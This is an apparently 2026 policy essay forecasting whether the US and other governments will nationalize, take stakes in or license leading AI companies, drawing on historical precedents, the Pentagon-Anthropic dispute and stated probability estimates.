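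In his November 2025 order creating the Genesis Mission, President Trump also compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission is more modest. The Department of Energy is combining its scientific data and supercomputers into a system for AI-assisted research. Private AI companies are helping, but the order doesn't take anything from them.

### The Manhattan Project analogy

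As the analogy suggests, a frightened government can act quickly. The Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942 and had working bombs three years later. AI may also need protection that companies can't provide. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) without government help.

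Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds that many use the comparison to warn against failed policies or to make ambitious proposals seem possible. Neither purpose requires the two technologies to be very similar, but forecasting does. The critics she cites point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private organizations do much of the research, and that AI is digital and hard to detect.

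The private companies that own AI matter most for a forecast about ownership, because the Manhattan Project had no such owners to displace. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $30 billion in a single round, close to the cost of the entire Manhattan Project in today's money. In November it sold shares to the public in the biggest initial offering in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

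### Does the state always take charge?

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues from the history of nuclear weapons, space, telecommunications and cryptography that the state always takes charge of "national security applications". The claim does not extend to ownership of the underlying science, which the paper treats as separate from control over strategic uses.

Encryption counts against a stricter version of the claim, that the state always gets to use a technology on its own terms. The paper concedes that the government lost in practice but argues that the government had first established a principle of state access. That principle is weak evidence of authority because the government could not enforce it.

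The paper's point about open-weight models is more useful for a forecast. Because their developers publish the weights, a government can run these models on its own computers without the developer's permission. To run a radio station in 1917, the Navy had to displace the owner, but a state and a company can each run a copy of the same model. A government that can get a copy has less reason to take over the company.

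### Rival analogies

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, cite spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power as precedents. They would turn the companies' research into something like national laboratories and run their data centres as public utilities. The precedents fit badly because the American state originated space launch and nuclear power, and AT&T did much of the country's telephone research as a private company. France's takeover of the struggling computer maker Bull in 1982 is a closer match, and Bull later lost large sums. Market rejection of the two AI companies also looked less likely after Anthropic's share sale, three months after the essay appeared.

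The R Street Institute argues against state ownership by citing regulated communications and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to help reform the board, concluded that the industry had captured it and that abolition was the only effective remedy. But the companies in these cases were private and licensed, so the history is a better argument against badly designed licensing than against nationalization.

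Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes keeping AGI companies private, under government rules, and selling their shares widely around the world, so that powerful shareholders have a personal interest in resisting expropriation. He would let investors from any one foreign country own up to perhaps 20% of a company. The American Marconi case weighs against this part of the plan, because the Navy wanted the company to have a new owner on account of its British shareholders. Millions of American shareholders would probably protect a company better than foreign ones.

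### AI on the nine conditions

The table applies the conditions from the seventeen American technologies to AI in late 2026.

| Condition | AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| War or acute crisis | – | Rivalry with China, like the Cold War, does not count without a major war |
| State as builder | – | Private companies build the leading models, though public money paid for much early research |
| State as main buyer | – | Anthropic made its record share sale while the Pentagon was excluding it |
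| Scarce material or site that can be guarded | part | States can track chips and guard data centres, but anyone can copy a published model |
| Cost beyond private means | – | Private investors are still paying |
| Natural monopoly | – | Several companies are close competitors |
| Foreign control of a key firm | – | The leading American developers are under American control |
| Capable private firms already in place | yes | They build the models the government wants |
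| Large civilian market | yes | Businesses and consumers are the main customers |

These entries match those for genetic engineering in 1976. They differ from those for public-key encryption in 1993 only on the condition of a scarce material or guarded site. Both technologies stayed private under special rules.

A major war would change the comparison. AI would then differ from genetic engineering on one condition, and from the telephones of 1918, which Wilson's government took over, by only half a step on each of two entries.

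The table also leaves out how dangerous people think a technology is. In the late 1970s, genetic engineers told Congress that they had overstated the risks of their work. AI executives are now telling Congress that AI's risks are growing, so the match with genetic engineering may be less reassuring than it looks.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the Fable directive

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, the government gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. Otherwise, the government would either exclude it from military supply chains or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act.

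The government chose to exclude Anthropic, which challenged the two orders in separate courts, with opposite results. In August a district court in California struck down one order as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That order rested on a different law, which in the court's view did not require the company to have a hostile motive (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

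Excluding a supplier is close to the opposite of taking it over, because the state gives up whatever control its contracts gave it. The dispute also suggests that the state doesn't always get a technology on its own terms, because the day after the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that contained much the same two limits.

But the government still wants Anthropic's models. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials cite the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities. If the armed forces come to depend on such a model, they may prefer to compel its developer to supply it rather than exclude the company.

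In June the government moved closer to licensing. A presidential order rejected compulsory licences but created a voluntary 30-day arrangement for giving officials access to new models before release. The government then issued the export directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. The Cairo Review reports that officials believed they knew a way around the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5, and that Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. No law settled who should decide, so officials and companies improvised.

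### Federal stakes and the power to block models

By early December 2026 the American government had taken no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, though politicians and executives had been discussing the idea for months.

| Measure or proposal | Status | Level on the scale of control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon | Agreed in February | 4, for military work only |
| Export licences for two Anthropic models | Temporary, from June | 5 |
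| Sanders's 50% federal stake | Proposed in June | 3, and arguably a takeover |
| Altman's 5% stake | Floated by July | 3 |
| White House accord on safety controls | Signed in September, voluntary | 6 |
| Amodei's power to block models | Proposed in June and November | 5 |

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own a 50% stake in the large AI companies. President Trump said in June that his economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Sam Altman reportedly suggested a much smaller stake, with leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In a company valued at $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion and a 50% stake $500 billion, compared with the $8.9 billion that the Intel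 stake cost. To acquire half of a company that size, the government would need either an enormous budget or a law that made the owners hand over shares.

In October Trump said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?* reports that he ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies when asked directly. A minority stake is plausible because his administration already owns stakes in 41 private businesses, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, which cites that count, notes that earlier governments usually bought shares during wars or crises and with approval from Congress. Trump's officials disagree about going further. Treasury Secretary Scott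 Bessent objected to a stake in Nvidia, arguing that the company needs no aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

On 30 November the companies themselves asked for stronger rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted Congress to let the government block the training or release of dangerous models. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

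These requests have precedents, although Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, presents them as a break with how most businesses have always behaved. Companies have often asked the state to intervene when it could solve a problem they could not. General Electric wanted a government-chartered radio monopoly in 1919, and reactor makers wanted a cap on their liability in 1957. Amodei's problem is that a company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than small ones.

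American AI companies therefore operate mostly under ordinary private ownership, with contracts for some military work and occasional, improvised licensing. Amodei's proposal would make the licensing permanent.

### China

The Chinese government has more power over its AI companies than the American government has over its own, so it may have less need to own them. The Cairo Review calls its approach "state steering". Companies must register their models, and officials influence the companies through procurement, access to computing power and partnerships with state enterprises. Since 2021, a state fund has also held 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, a leading AI developer, and a seat on the subsidiary's board. The stake, though tiny, makes the subsidiary a mixed company.

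A takeover could drive away the engineers the companies depend on. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, if war over Taiwan looked likely, or if American companies crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then, it expects Beijing to try tighter licensing and compulsory access before expropriation. China has taken over less of its AI industry than its political system might suggest, so a country's type of government is a poor guide to who will own its AI companies.

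### Conditional expectations

The estimates below are for at least one leading American AI developer by the end of 2035. They are judgements that start from the historical record. They overlap because a company could have a state shareholder, a defence contract and a licence at once.

| Outcome | Without a major war | With a major war | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership or operating control | 5% | 20% | Telephones, 1918 |
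| Mixed company with a minority state stake | 35% | 40% | Intel, 2025 |
| Contract that lets the state start and stop development of the best models | 15% | 50% | Radar, 1940 |
| Law that lets the state block training or release | 60% | 80% | Private reactors after 1954 |

**State ownership or operating control.** Eight of the seventeen technologies did not originate with the state, and the American government took over none of them in peacetime. With a starting probability of 10%, the formula for a run without successes gives 1/(10 + 8), or about 5.6%. For wartime, aeroplanes, radio and telephones were in private hands when the United States entered the First World War, and all three, along with penicillin production, were in private hands when it entered the Second. The government took over two of these seven industries, or 29%. Since one administration was responsible for both, 20% seems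 more reasonable. The overall chance then depends on how likely a major war is:

chance of a takeover = *w* × 20% + (1 − *w*) × 5%

If *w*, the chance of a major war by 2035, is 10%, the result is 6.5%. That is a little above the forecasting workshop's estimate of 4%, which left out takeovers of finished systems.

**Mixed company.** COMSAT is the only mixed company among the seventeen, which would suggest a chance of about 6% for AI. That is too low now that the government has bought into dozens of companies and a leading AI executive has offered it shares. But months of talks have produced no deal, and a later president may not share Trump's interest.

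**Direction by contract.** Some military work under contract is already certain. A contract that gave the state control over the best models would be a much larger step, because the companies earn most of their money from civilian customers. The workshop put a government-led project run by a contractor or consortium at 23%. War raises the estimate sharply, because the United States relied on contracts for aircraft, radar and much else in the 1940s.

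Congress eventually required federal licences for private radio stations, reactors and rocket launches. AI companies' own requests and the Democrats' victories in the November elections make a licensing law for AI more likely. The main reason for doubt is that Congress considered sixteen bills on biotechnology and passed none.

After a serious AI accident, governments would probably expand licensing more than state ownership. The anthrax attacks of 2001 led to stricter rules for laboratories, and after the Challenger disaster the US government gave private companies more of the launch business. Japan did take control of TEPCO after Fukushima, but it did so because the company could not pay its bills. A government might also take over an AI company that caused more damage than it could pay for.

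### The case for a higher estimate

In peacetime, governments have rarely taken over a supplier that could deliver what they needed. This favours private ownership of AI only if the government needs good models. If it mainly needs assurance that the models are safe, the companies admit they may be unable to provide it. Altman and Brockman wrote that even perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its makers intend, might be beyond human control.

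Hart and colleagues' argument about harms that a contract can't specify raises the same concern. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete test of whether a superintelligence is safe, so a government that took the danger seriously might not trust any contract or licence.

The government could also centralize AI without buying a company. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of scarce materials and facilities. If the government reserved most advanced computing for its own project, it might in effect prevent anyone else from training the best models. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this, but Congress could pass a clearer law. The record makes this route more plausible than seizure, because the American state has mostly controlled technologies it built itself.

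A forecaster who expects AI to become that dangerous within ten years could reasonably put the chance of state ownership or operating control at 20% or more, even without a war.

### The case for a lower estimate

Cheng and Katzke argue in *Soft Nationalization* that the government will increase its control gradually. It can require reports, impose security rules, and limit a company's customers or computing power, combining these measures as its concerns grow. They expect total nationalization only as a last resort, because buying the largest technology companies would be impractical and their AI laboratories are closely tied to the rest of their business. In addition, the government mainly wants control over security uses, which it can have without owning the companies.

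The events of 2026 fit this argument well. The government excluded one company, restricted its exports and arranged early access to new models, all without taking an ownership stake. If it can keep using such measures, the chance of a takeover in peacetime may be nearer 1% than 5%.

A government can still take companies over if gradual control fails. French air ministers spent eight years pressing the airframe makers to merge before Pierre Cot nationalized most of them. The low estimate therefore depends on whether AI companies do what the government asks, as Anthropic did in June when it complied with the export directive despite disagreeing with it.
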